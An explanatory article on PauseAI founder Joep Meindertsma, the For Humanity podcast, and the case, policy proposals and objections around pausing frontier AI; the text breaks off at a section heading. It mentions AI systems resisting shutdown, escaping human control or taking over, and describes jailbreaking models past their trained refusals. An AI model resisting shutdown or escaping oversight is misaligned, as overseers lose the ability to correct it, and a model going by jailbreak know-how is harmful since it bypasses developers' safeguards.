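# Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI, on the For Humanity podcast

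## The podcast, its host and the founding of PauseAI

John Sherman, a former television journalist, interviewed Joep Meindertsma on *For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast*. Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI in 2023. The interview is of interest because Sherman made his show for the general public, whom PauseAI still had to win over. PauseAI's first members had come mostly from technical jobs.

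PauseAI campaigns for a pause on training AI models above a set level of power until developers can show that such models are safe. The pause would allow existing models and narrow systems that do one kind of job to continue. It targets frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because companies could turn those models into superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Meindertsma and the podcast's host both fear existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

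### A show about extinction

Sherman released the first episode, "Please Look Up", on 30 October 2023. He had previously won Peabody, duPont-Columbia and Emmy awards, according to The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, and he aimed the new show at "regular people". The early episodes, listed in *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, introduce the subject step by step. Two of them explain the main unsolved technical problems. Next is a two-part interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher at the University of Louisville, and in the seventh episode Sherman asks a group of mothers for their reactions.

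For a long time, Sherman kept the podcast to the risk of human extinction from AI and left out more familiar complaints, such as bias or lost jobs. By 2026 he was also talking to guests about data centres, unemployment and one woman's attachment to a chatbot, according to the notes in Play Podcasts' *For Humanity*.

The podcast's name also changed, from "An AI Safety Podcast" in 2023 to "An AI Risk Podcast" in episode titles by August 2024, although the standing description kept the old name into the autumn. The newer name fits better, since AI safety is a field of research and Sherman's subject was the danger from AI. The show had a small audience; an interview with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, had about 3,900 views around the time it reached the podcast feed in November 2024.

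Sherman openly supported PauseAI. In his 2024 episode notes, he told listeners to "JOIN THE FIGHT, help Pause AI!!!!" and gave them the time of PauseAI's weekly online meeting and a link to its advice on local organising. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was a guest that October. For episode 56, released on 19 December 2024, he went to Washington with Felix De Simone and Louis Berman of PauseAI, and the three lobbied House and Senate staff for AI regulation. The notes to that episode and many later ones included the line "SUPPORT PAUSE AI", and from March 2025 they also advertised Berman's book. Sherman was still close to the movement in March 2026, when he travelled to its gathering in Brussels.

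Under dozens of episodes, Sherman wrote that the programme "is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." By the summer of 2024 he had added that it was a long public service announcement. That is a fair description. When he retold a public debate on AI risk in episode 6, he renamed the two sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". In September 2024 he estimated the chance of AI doom at 75%.

A host with those views has little reason to press a guest like Meindertsma on whether the danger is real. Sherman could be hard on allies about tactics, though. In March 2025 he asked Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, why the institute was holding on to a donation of more than $650 million, then asked for $10 million of it to fund Sherman's own media projects. The interview is therefore good evidence of what Meindertsma believes and how he explains it to a lay audience, but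 weaker evidence of how well his case withstands skeptical questions.

Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), in which Spencer Greenberg interviewed Meindertsma, is a better source for that. Greenberg is worried about AI himself, but he kept asking for definitions and raising objections. Meindertsma conceded that he does not know exactly how to define a provably safe AI system and is not convinced that anyone can build one.

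### The argument that alarmed both men

The argument starts with the companies' goal of building systems more capable than people, since a system that outdoes people at most things will also outdo them at dangerous things. Sherman's notes usually use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for the feared system. People define the term in different ways, as Meindertsma remarked in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*.

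Meindertsma's favourite example, from his own trade, is the zero-day, a software flaw that the software's makers have not discovered. He told Greenberg that finding one costs around $100,000. If an AI could find them for a few cents each, most people would use it to repair their software, but repairs take weeks, and a few attackers could do a lot of damage in that time.

The next claim is that developers cannot reliably control what they build. Nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable system pursues the goals its makers intend, which is called the alignment problem. Meindertsma's evidence on Clearer Thinking was jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. He said users have done this to virtually every large language model on the market. Jailbreaking shows that companies cannot make their models follow their rules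 reliably. The usual extinction argument also requires either a model with something like its own aims, which jailbreaking does not demonstrate, or a person who wants to do enormous harm.

Developers also cannot predict what a model will do by examining its internals. Sherman devoted all of episode 3 to this interpretability problem. Meindertsma stressed that, as a result, a company finds out what a new model can do only after training it. Training is so expensive that each new model has to be much bigger than the last to justify the cost, so companies move in large jumps where caution would call for small steps.

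Competition turns these two problems into an emergency, because a company that slows down to solve them loses ground to one that does not. Meindertsma gave Greenberg the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for seven months while it worked on making the model more controllable. Google then rushed out its rival, Bard, and by Meindertsma's account did not mention safety. He guessed that the heads of the leading labs understand the danger but carry on because each trusts himself more than he trusts the others.

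Together, the premises imply that somebody is likely to build a system that nobody can control. Meindertsma adds that governments can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody gets a second try after building a hostile superhuman system.

One of Greenberg's two central objections was that intelligence is not a single quantity. GPT-4 knew more than any human but was less intelligent than most people in other ways, so there may never be a moment when "superintelligence" arrives, only a series of separate improvements. Meindertsma largely agreed. He asked Greenberg to picture a chart with a spike for each ability, and argued that some combinations of spikes are dangerous whether or not the AI counts as superintelligent. This version of the argument is easier to accept because it assumes less, but it also makes extinction a less certain outcome, since an AI that is superb at hacking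 and mediocre at everything else would cause a catastrophe that most people survive.

The other objection was that current systems are nowhere near that dangerous. Meindertsma replied that nobody can predict when the dangerous model will come, so the sensible course is to stop once the chance of building it becomes unacceptable. He thought there was already more than a 1% chance that the next training run would produce it, but he did not explain where that figure came from. A reader who accepts the rest of his argument could still disagree here, either because the figure looks too high or because a 1% risk seems worth taking for the benefits.

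Sherman's version was blunter and included a date. In the notes to the first episode, he wrote that the makers of AI admit their work could kill everyone "in as soon as 2-10 years". Within weeks the figure was two years, which meant the autumn of 2025. Since "as soon as" gives only an earliest date, the claim wasn't refuted when that date passed, but a lay listener would have taken it as a forecast.

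### From e-democracy to a protest movement

Meindertsma came to street protest from a career in software. He is a database engineer who co-founded Argu, an open-source platform that let citizens take part in political decisions online, and went on to run Ontola, a software firm that tries to give people more control over their data. His GitHub profile also lists a search engine for the meeting documents of Dutch public bodies, which more than 220 municipalities and provinces have joined. The profile includes AI safety among his interests, along with programming languages and music production.

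Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) first made Meindertsma worry about existential risk from AI. But he told Greenberg that for about seven years he treated it as an abstract puzzle, something that would happen after his lifetime and was somebody else's problem.

Then OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Meindertsma began to believe that it could happen soon, to people he knew. Around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, he cried every few days for about two months. On Clearer Thinking, he described this as grief and compared it to being diagnosed with a dangerous disease. He felt more sadness than anxiety, and was frustrated with people who agreed that the risk was real but carried on as before. He also spoke about it to Sarah in *Joep Meindertsma on founding PauseAI and strategies for communicating AI risk*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid. Sherman has been a guest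 on the same podcast to discuss how learning about extinction risk affects people, which suggests that he and Meindertsma shared some of this experience as well as a policy position.

Grief explains why Meindertsma acted when he did, but he gave Greenberg other reasons for choosing a pause. He wanted to give AI safety researchers more time, because he thought the companies would finish before they did. He said he would switch to a better strategy if he heard of one. He also objected that a small group of people was deciding the fate of humanity while everyone else had no say, which is consistent with his years of building tools for public participation.

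Meindertsma had another reason for wanting a movement and not just a policy paper. When he told people about the risk, many refused to believe it, and others said they would rather not think about it. He attributed much of this to helplessness, because people find it very hard to take in a threat they can do nothing about. He hoped that giving them something to do, even writing to a representative, would make the risk easier to believe. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence beyond his own conversations.

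Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the group's *About Us* page. Its first public act, a protest in Brussels, drew seven people.

### The open letter and the first members

Others had already called for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least six months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no leading lab paused.

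Meindertsma wanted the same halt without a fixed end date. He explained on Clearer Thinking that PauseAI asks for a pause that lasts as long as it takes to make AI safe. A company can wait out a six-month pause, whereas a conditional pause puts the burden on developers to show that they have met the condition. Greenberg pointed out that this makes the demand vague, because nobody running an AI company could say when the pause would end, and Meindertsma conceded the point.

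Signing a letter also commits people to very little. Meindertsma gave the example of Musk, who said he would press a button to pause AI if he had one, but started a new AI company because he did not. In a race like this, a statement of concern does not change what anyone does. Somebody has to keep up the pressure after the news coverage ends. Meindertsma recalled that when PauseAI began, it was a new story for journalists because nobody else was protesting.

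He also thought the public was already on his side, citing surveys in which around 70% of people wanted AI development to slow down and around 60% supported a ban on superintelligence. Greenberg replied that people may tell pollsters this and then vote on health care and schools, and Meindertsma thought he was probably right. The exchange supports the case for a lasting campaign but suggests it would not be easy, since many people held the opinion but hardly anyone felt it strongly enough to act. In October 2024, a year and a half after the letter, Sherman and Elmore were still asking why the movement was so small.

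The early organisation was mostly a server on Discord, an online chat service. About 800 people had joined when Greenberg interviewed Meindertsma, some months before the interview was published in April 2024, and they talked every day about what to do. Some designed posters and others wrote to politicians, drafted policy or made videos. Anyone could pick a task. Many of the protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds, and Meindertsma told Greenberg that PauseAI was trying to change that. By May 2025 the group had a team for bringing in newcomers, led by Will Petillo, the guest on Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*.

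## What Meindertsma said in the interview

The interview appears to be episode 60 of *For Humanity*, "AI Risk Rising". Its release date is unconfirmed, but according to Play Podcasts, Sherman released episode 59 on 11 February 2025 and episode 61 on 12 March. Episode 60 therefore probably came out in the weeks after the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February.

Meindertsma had already explained his views on two other podcasts. On 22 February 2024, Sarah released a 47-minute conversation with him about how it feels to take extinction seriously, how to persuade other people, and what he thought of recent AI policy. Greenberg's longer interview, released on Clearer Thinking on 25 April 2024, contains the most detailed version of his argument about risk.

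### The danger

Sherman's listeners had heard some dramatic predictions before Meindertsma came on. In January 2025 Sherman previewed the year with Max Winga, an AI safety research engineer. In his notes, Sherman reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI that year, and asked "Will we survive the year?" In episode 59 Jad Tarifi, a former leader of Google's first generative AI team, talked about his company's work towards a world with trillions of AGI-enabled robots by 2035.

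Unlike such predictions, Meindertsma's zero-day example on Clearer Thinking describes how an AI would cause a catastrophe. Several steps in the example could fail.

The argument starts with a fall in the price of software flaws. At Meindertsma's figure of $100,000 per flaw, an attacker with $1 million can afford ten. At five cents each, the same money would pay for 20 million, so the attacker would run out of flaws before running out of money. But once software makers have found and repaired the flaws that an AI can detect, their products are safer than before. The danger is greatest between the AI's arrival and the end of the repairs.

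The next step in the argument is that attackers use this period better than defenders, because an attack can start at once and repairs take weeks. That is true if both sides get the AI on the same day. A developer could give makers of important software a few months' head start, which would remove much of the attackers' advantage. The head start would not help people whose devices never receive updates, and it would fail if somebody stole the model first.

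The example strongly supports controlling who gets a model and when. It supports a halt to training less strongly, because the argument for a halt also depends on a model being dangerous before its release, either because a thief could copy it or because it could act against its developer's wishes.

Greenberg had objected that existing systems were nowhere near this dangerous. Meindertsma replied that nobody can predict when a dangerous one will come. That reply is less convincing for hacking than for superintelligence, because testers can measure how many flaws each new model finds, and a rising number would probably give a developer some warning. His best answer is that companies train in large jumps, since the trend may then give little warning before a dangerous model.

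### The 14% figure

Meindertsma's case also relies on expert opinion. Corporate Crime Reporter published its interview with him together with warnings from Bengio, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute MIRI. All four thought AI could be catastrophic, but their claims differed. Hawking said full AI "could" end the human race, whereas Yudkowsky said everyone "will" die if development goes ahead. Bengio suggested a ban on powerful systems "that are given autonomy and agency", which would not cover a powerful model that only answers questions.

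A survey is better evidence than a selection of quotations because it includes researchers who are not worried. Meindertsma's figure of 14% for the chance of very bad outcomes matches a result from the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about 17% of them responded. It asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

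The mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, but the median was 5%. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or less, and a minority with much higher answers pulled up the mean. Even 5% is alarming when the outcome may be extinction. But a listener who hears that AI researchers put the risk at 14% will probably assume, wrongly, that a typical researcher thinks so.

The figure also doesn't measure how soon the respondents expected the machines. They assumed that the machines would exist at some point, so someone who expected them in a century could give the same answer as someone who expected them in five years. Meindertsma's case for an immediate pause therefore needs a separate argument that the danger is close.

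### Why governments had not acted

Governments had taken AI safety more seriously before the Paris summit. Britain hosted the first AI summit in November 2023, which focused solely on safety, and a second followed in Seoul in May 2024. France changed the focus from safety to "action", which in practice meant getting people and businesses to use AI, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains.

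*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. The organisers sidelined the 100 scientists who had prepared the International AI Safety Report on what researchers agree about the dangers. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, their plans for handling dangerous models, in time for Paris, but the French organisers left any follow-up out of the programme.

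The summit ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) reports that sixty parties signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Their refusal is weak evidence that the two governments were ignoring extinction risk, because the statement was about aligning AI with the United Nations' development goals. The lack of follow-up on the companies' earlier promises is stronger evidence, because those promises were specific and governments could have checked them without a new law or treaty.

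There are several explanations for this inaction, and they suggest different remedies. One, which Meindertsma had accepted on Clearer Thinking, is that voters may worry about AI but vote on other issues. If so, a campaign that makes AI matter more to voters should help.

Sherman later heard two other explanations from guests. Bill Foster, a physicist in the US Congress, argued on the show in December 2025 that Congress is structurally unable to respond fast enough and that rivalry between countries distorts every conversation about safety. Public pressure could make Congress care more about AI without making it act much faster.

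Peter Sparber, who helped plan the tobacco industry's successful fight against regulation, was more pessimistic. In January 2026 he told Sherman that AI companies were using the same methods, and that public outrage rarely turns into effective policy because a rich industry can delay and weaken the rules. He wanted campaigners to make unsafe AI bad for business through legal liability, local resistance and pressure from investors. If Sparber is right, persuading the public is not enough; people also have to act on their anger in ways that cost the companies money.

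France's emphasis on adoption points to a simpler reason: governments hoped AI would make their countries richer, and a pause would delay that. A campaign then has to convince ministers that the risk outweighs the economic gain, and the message that persuades a worried parent may not persuade them.

### Talking to the public

Meindertsma's answer to public helplessness was to give people something to do.

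Sherman came to a similar conclusion. In April 2026 he talked to Daniel Roher, an Oscar-nominated documentary maker, about why the public was so passive. The episode's Apple Podcasts notes cite polls in which roughly 80% of people agreed that AI was risky, and describe a sense of agency as "the missing piece". The polls do not prove this. Someone who feels powerless and someone who cares more about the cost of health care would both tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and then do nothing, but giving them a task might mobilise the first and probably not the second.

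Sherman's own experience fits the theory better. He told Roher that he put the chance of doom within two to five years at 75–80%, but was in the best mental state of his life. Walking around the harbour in Baltimore, he felt more present and grateful than ever. This is very different from Meindertsma's grief in 2023, before he founded PauseAI. By 2026 Sherman had spent more than two years working on the problem, which may have protected him from despair. He may also just have a different temperament.

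Campaigners also have to decide which version of the danger to describe. Sherman argued to Roher that if intelligent beings are curious by nature, a vastly more intelligent system would have no reason to put up with human control. Roher replied that such a system might just as easily become a benevolent guide. Sherman's argument is open to this reply because the listener has to guess what a superhuman mind would want.

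In an episode released in May 2026, Sherman explained the argument that AI could cause human extinction to Elena Schlossberg, who had spent 12 years fighting data centres in Virginia and had not heard it laid out this way before. She did not believe that AI would become self-aware, but she accepted that people could rely on an AI that makes mistakes quickly and on a huge scale, and that it could set off "the end of mankind". She compared this to *WarGames*, a film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than *The Terminator*.

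Two guests are a tiny sample, and Schlossberg already distrusted the industry. Still, their reactions support using the kind of example that Meindertsma gave Greenberg. A listener can follow the zero-day story without deciding whether machines have desires, and can picture the damage. But the story does not end in extinction, so a campaigner who uses it has to add another argument or make a smaller claim. Other guests advised Sherman to make the smaller claim. Jacob Ward, a technology journalist, argued in December 2025 that talking only about extinction alienates the public.

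Sherman's show did not follow the practical part of Meindertsma's advice very well. The notes to the episodes before and after his interview included requests for listeners to donate between $1 and $100 a month to the podcast, email Sherman, support PauseAI and support Stop AI, a separate protest group. Newcomers had to follow a link to find out what "support" meant. By August 2025, the notes had a clearer request at the top, with a link for people who wanted to demand AI safety laws.

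## What PauseAI asks governments to do

PauseAI sets out the laws it wants in a short document, the PauseAI Proposal, which it occasionally revises. The version dated 4 February 2025 was probably current when Sherman released his interview with Meindertsma. By April 2026 PauseAI had changed some important details, but it still wanted an international treaty to bring about the pause.

### What would stop

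PauseAI (2025) wants governments to ban training any general AI model that passes any of three limits, unless its developer can guarantee that the model will be safe. The limits are 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model; 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training; and an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

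Nearly all narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are small enough to stay under the limits. But PauseAI avoids defining "narrow". In an early edition of its replies to critics, *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, PauseAI worried that companies would stretch the definition. In a later edition, it adds that a very powerful video model might learn enough about the world to make a film of an AI planning a successful takeover.

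The limits apply to training because testing a model before release comes too late, as Meindertsma argued on Clearer Thinking. By then a dangerous model already exists, and somebody can steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's Llama. Users can also give a model new tools or a long-term memory after the tests, which may let it do things the testers never saw.

PauseAI also wants models tested before release. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve deployments and new training runs. Developers would need its approval to train models above a much lower size threshold, such as PauseAI's example of one billion parameters. That threshold would cover models small enough to run on a phone, so the agency would need a large staff or a higher threshold.

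One country could enact some of PauseAI's other demands without a treaty. PauseAI wants governments to ban training on copyrighted material and to hold developers liable for crimes people commit with their models. Both measures would slow companies down.

### What PauseAI changed

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) was still asking for a treaty, signed by all UN members, to halt models "more powerful than GPT-4". By February 2025, it defined the limit by a model's score on the MMLU benchmark instead. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold hardly changed, but outsiders could now check whether a model exceeded it.

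The February 2025 version also calls for a process that is faster than ordinary treaty-making, includes the United States and China, and cannot be vetoed by any single country. PauseAI did not explain how this would work. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so if one refused, the others would in practice have to go ahead without it and then put pressure on it.

The April 2026 version (PauseAI, 2026) names the agency the AI Safety Agency. It also newly allows a large enough coalition of countries to veto the release of a superhuman AI, even a safe one, if they object to its instructions or to the values its developers gave it. This veto would make the pause harder to end, though PauseAI had also made it easier to start.

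PauseAI's position on countries acting alone is less settled. In the February 2025 version, it said that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause right now, although it did not expect them to hold out for long without others. In mid-2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, described that organisation's demand as "a binding international treaty, never a unilateral pause" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*.

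PauseAI US puts its demand more simply. London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?* quotes this headline from the group's website: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe". In early 2024 Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, said that the United States should pause whether or not China does. The two organisations could therefore have given different answers on whether the United States should wait for China.

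PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes another route. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that companies use for training, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped work, the whole industry would have to pause. That is too strong, since companies could keep training on the chips they already own, though they would struggle to expand.

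### How a training limit works

Training compute is the most practical of the three limits because a developer can calculate it before training. PauseAI admits that it is hard to predict a model's abilities before training it, so nobody can be sure of its MMLU score in advance.

A language model learns by reading text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting its parameters to predict the next one better. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives a standard estimate:

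training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the example model would take 3.6 times the compute PauseAI's limit allows, although the model has less than half the parameters allowed by the size limit. To meet the compute limit, the developer could cut the training text to about 4.2 trillion tokens or shrink the model to about 110 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is almost exactly the size of the example model.

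The size limit covers models that the compute limit misses. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 30 billion per token would need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, so it would exceed the size limit while staying under the compute limit.

MIRI has drafted an example treaty with a stricter limit. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the model in the example exceeds 36 times over. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval for them. MIRI would also limit post-training, the further training a company gives a model after the main run, to 10^23 FLOP, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving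 cars.

Any fixed limit gets weaker over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose better methods halve the amount needed every year. After ten years, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of PauseAI's limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would cover more developers with smaller computers.

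PauseAI therefore also wants to limit the publication of more efficient training methods and the development of faster chips. In 2025 it compared the publication limits to bans on illegal pornography, and in 2026 it pointed to biosecurity, where it says limits on dangerous research have worked quite well. Biosecurity is the closer comparison, but a biologist can often recognise a dangerous experiment, whereas a method that makes training cheaper helps harmless and dangerous models alike. Limits on research and chips are much more intrusive than a limit on giant data centres, and PauseAI concedes that they would be harder to enforce.

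Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. Tan objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI's plan suits a period when progress came mainly from bigger training runs. The formula above leaves out computing at run time, so a training limit alone would not stop this kind of progress. PauseAI also supports pausing the relevant run-time improvements, but inspectors could enforce that only by monitoring how people use chips after training.

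### Watching the chips

PauseAI's list of ways to catch cheats includes tracking chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. The physical scale of training makes this plausible. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 chips about three and a half months. A building with that many chips is hard to hide, and so is its power supply.

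MIRI's treaty shows how governments might do the monitoring. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a council, initially the United States and China, would decide unanimously and oversee a technical body that tracks chips and checks how people use them. Countries would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so most home computers would be exempt. Some training runs would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body could stop a run if the results were alarming.

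The 16-chip limit makes sense given the ban at 10^24 FLOP, since a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach that threshold. But it would reach 10^22 FLOP in only 18 days, so somebody could do smaller runs without declaring them. A hundred such clusters, hidden and working together over the internet, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if the connections did not slow them down. The connections would slow them down in practice, but PauseAI warns about new methods for this kind of decentralised training.

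Counting chips is also easier than finding out what people use them for. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI computing from the dangerous kind. An operator could use the same data centre to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Inspectors would need access to records of the work, which companies and armies would want to keep secret.

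In 2023 a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* wrote that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one. Plans are now much more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the paper on MIRI's treaty, argues that its measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today. It also says that advances in AI could weaken them and that the political will is missing. Enforcement now looks feasible against large data centres, at least on paper, but much less so against small clusters, better algorithms or a government that refuses inspections.

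### Would China and less careful companies carry on?

Greenberg raised the most familiar objection to a pause, that companies or countries that care less about safety would overtake the responsible developers who obeyed it. Meindertsma agreed that a careless pause would have this result. He said that fines would not be enough and that governments would have to control who gets the chips, to make training a large model physically difficult.

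This is a good answer for criminal groups and small companies, which cannot build their own chip industry, but a weaker one for China, which has the money and engineers to try. PauseAI says countries should punish a government that breaks the treaty, usually with economic sanctions but with military force in extreme cases. Threatening a nuclear power with force also risks catastrophe, and PauseAI does not say how governments should weigh that risk against the risk from AI.

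Elmore answered a listener's question about China on The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She argued that the United States was ahead and should pause first, because China might be developing AI mainly to keep up. She also found it odd to reject a pause because China might not join, since that amounts to choosing to die earlier. This second argument works if superintelligence will kill everyone no matter who builds it, but someone who thinks an American company has a better chance of controlling it than a Chinese one has a reason to stay ahead.

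The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Da Rui and Fournes point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic AI risk, and that in 2025 China added loss of control to the dangers listed in its AI safety framework. But they mention reports that Beijing is preparing to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. China may be willing to negotiate, but it is unlikely to stop just because the United States does.

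A pause could also let careless companies catch up with the leaders, whose founders, PauseAI notes, were at least worried about the risks. PauseAI replies that this would matter if the pause ended on a set date, but that under its plan nobody could build an unsafe model after the pause either. This reply depends on the agency still being able to enforce the rules when it has many more capable companies to watch.

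### The hardware overhang

The AI researcher Nora Belrose raises a more technical objection, which PauseAI quotes in its replies to critics. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, companies could use this stock of unused computing power, called a hardware overhang, to suddenly train far more powerful models. Safety researchers would have no experience with models of intermediate power.

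Elmore called the combination of more chips and better algorithms the most serious technical objection to a pause. She replied that chipmakers would make fewer chips if AI companies stopped buying them, because demand from other uses, such as making Pixar films, is limited. She said algorithms would also improve more slowly.

This underestimates how many chips companies need to run existing models, which PauseAI would leave legal. If more people used those models every year, chipmakers would still have plenty of customers. PauseAI has a stronger reply. It would also pause the relevant hardware improvements, and it would not lift the pause until developers know how to build safe AI, even on the newest chips. When the pause ended, the agency could also raise the limit gradually to prevent one enormous jump.

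Nobody knows how large the jump would be without these precautions, so *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for precedents in other inventions. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) instead favours letting progress continue much more slowly so that understanding can keep up. That would reduce the overhang, but somebody would still have to set the speed and check that companies obeyed it.

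### Safety research without new models

Belrose also argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would hurt the research it is meant to help. In her view, researchers who worked from theory before powerful models existed achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which people would accept plausible but false theories because nobody could test them.

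Meindertsma wants a pause mainly to give safety researchers more time. Elmore added that the theorists had been a tiny group with little money, and that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might do better. Researchers could look for a different design that is safer from the start. She did not claim to know they would succeed.

A pause would still leave researchers with existing models to test, which weakens Belrose's objection. Researchers do not fully understand these models and could study them for years, but they might miss dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

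PauseAI would address that by letting the agency approve certain larger training runs for research if their safety is assured. But if a run is meant to find out how to make such a model safe, nobody can give that assurance beforehand. The agency would have to accept some risk or refuse the experiments Belrose considers most useful.

### Who would control the agency?

A listener to Elmore's interview disliked the plan because it relies on centralised power. Elmore replied that only a democratic government should be able to halt AI progress.

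Meindertsma and Greenberg discussed a more extreme version of the problem, the campaign group ControlAI's proposal to give a single organisation the sole right to build frontier AI. Meindertsma thought this would probably be much safer than the present race, but accepted that such an organisation would have "all the power in the world" if it built superintelligence. He would still rather have it under democratic control than leave the job to OpenAI or DeepMind.

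PauseAI proposes an agency that would only approve or refuse other people's models. It does not propose a single developer, which it says people could exploit out of greed or stupidity. The agency would have less power to abuse than a single developer, but it could still favour one country's companies or misuse secrets its inspectors saw.

Democratic control is also hard to arrange for an agency that needs China as a member. MIRI's rule that the United States and China must agree would protect each from the other, but not smaller countries from both. PauseAI's new veto would help those countries block the release of a superhuman AI, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose work the agency had wrongly barred from publication. The treaty would need courts or some other way to appeal such decisions, and neither Elmore nor Meindertsma described one.

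### Proving that a model is safe

Meindertsma told Greenberg that a provably safe AI is one with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or helping someone make a biological weapon. He said developers should have this guarantee before they release the model, or even before they train it.

Greenberg doubted that this was possible, because an AI that finds zero-days can't identify who wrote the code it is given and so can't help only the defenders. He added that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, since someone could use it as a club, and that society has to accept some level of danger.

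Meindertsma conceded that he could not define the standard exactly, but suggested that it might be enough to show that an AI cannot escape human control. He would leave the details to mathematicians and safety experts. Democratic societies would then agree on who would own and control the AI before deciding when to restart.

This lower standard seems easier to meet, but it would not rule out his own example of criminals using an obedient AI to hack computers. The stricter standard would rule that out, but it might also make the pause permanent. PauseAI accepts that possibility and says governments should never allow such systems if nobody can solve the alignment problem. Elmore took the same view of a pause that had produced no progress after 50 years. She could imagine giving up the campaign if researchers learned to tell what a model would do from its parameters, without running it.

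In *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, described a treaty that would put the burden of proof on government AI safety institutes instead of developers. A pause would begin when the institutes decided that the risk had become unacceptable, so they would have to recognise the danger in time. Elmore had already rejected waiting for the perfect moment, which she compared to braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is.

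## The protests and the campaign up to December 2026

When Meindertsma founded PauseAI, no government had yet held a summit on the dangers of AI, so the group began by asking for one. On 23 May 2023, a handful of people protested outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels at lunchtime. PauseAI wanted governments, and the EU in particular, to organise a summit and pause AI development until they were prepared (PauseAI, 2023). It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic. One protester's placard read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable".

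PauseAI counts the Brussels protest as its first public action, although its early list of protests also includes ones at Google DeepMind's London office from 19 May and OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 May. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, recalled in Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the first London protest. By mid-August members had also protested at the UN building in New York, in Melbourne, in the Netherlands and four more times in London.

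### Why PauseAI went to summits

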